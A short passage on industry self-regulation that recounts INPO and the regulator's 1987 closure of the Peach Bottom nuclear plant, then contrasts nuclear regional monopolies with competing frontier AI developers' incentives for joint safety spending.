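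Peer pressure alone wasn't always enough, but a regulator with the power to stop operations made the industry's own inspectors much harder to ignore. INPO repeatedly warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management during the 1980s, with little effect. In 1987 the government's nuclear regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the company's management in a letter to its board, and the two top executives left in early 1988.

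In 1979 most nuclear companies were regional monopolies, so they could share safety information and pay for improvements without losing customers to one another. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers and staff, and an accident at one could send business to the others. A shared fear of accidents would therefore support joint safety spending only if developers expected the damage to fall on all of them, for example through regulation, insurance or a general loss of public trust.
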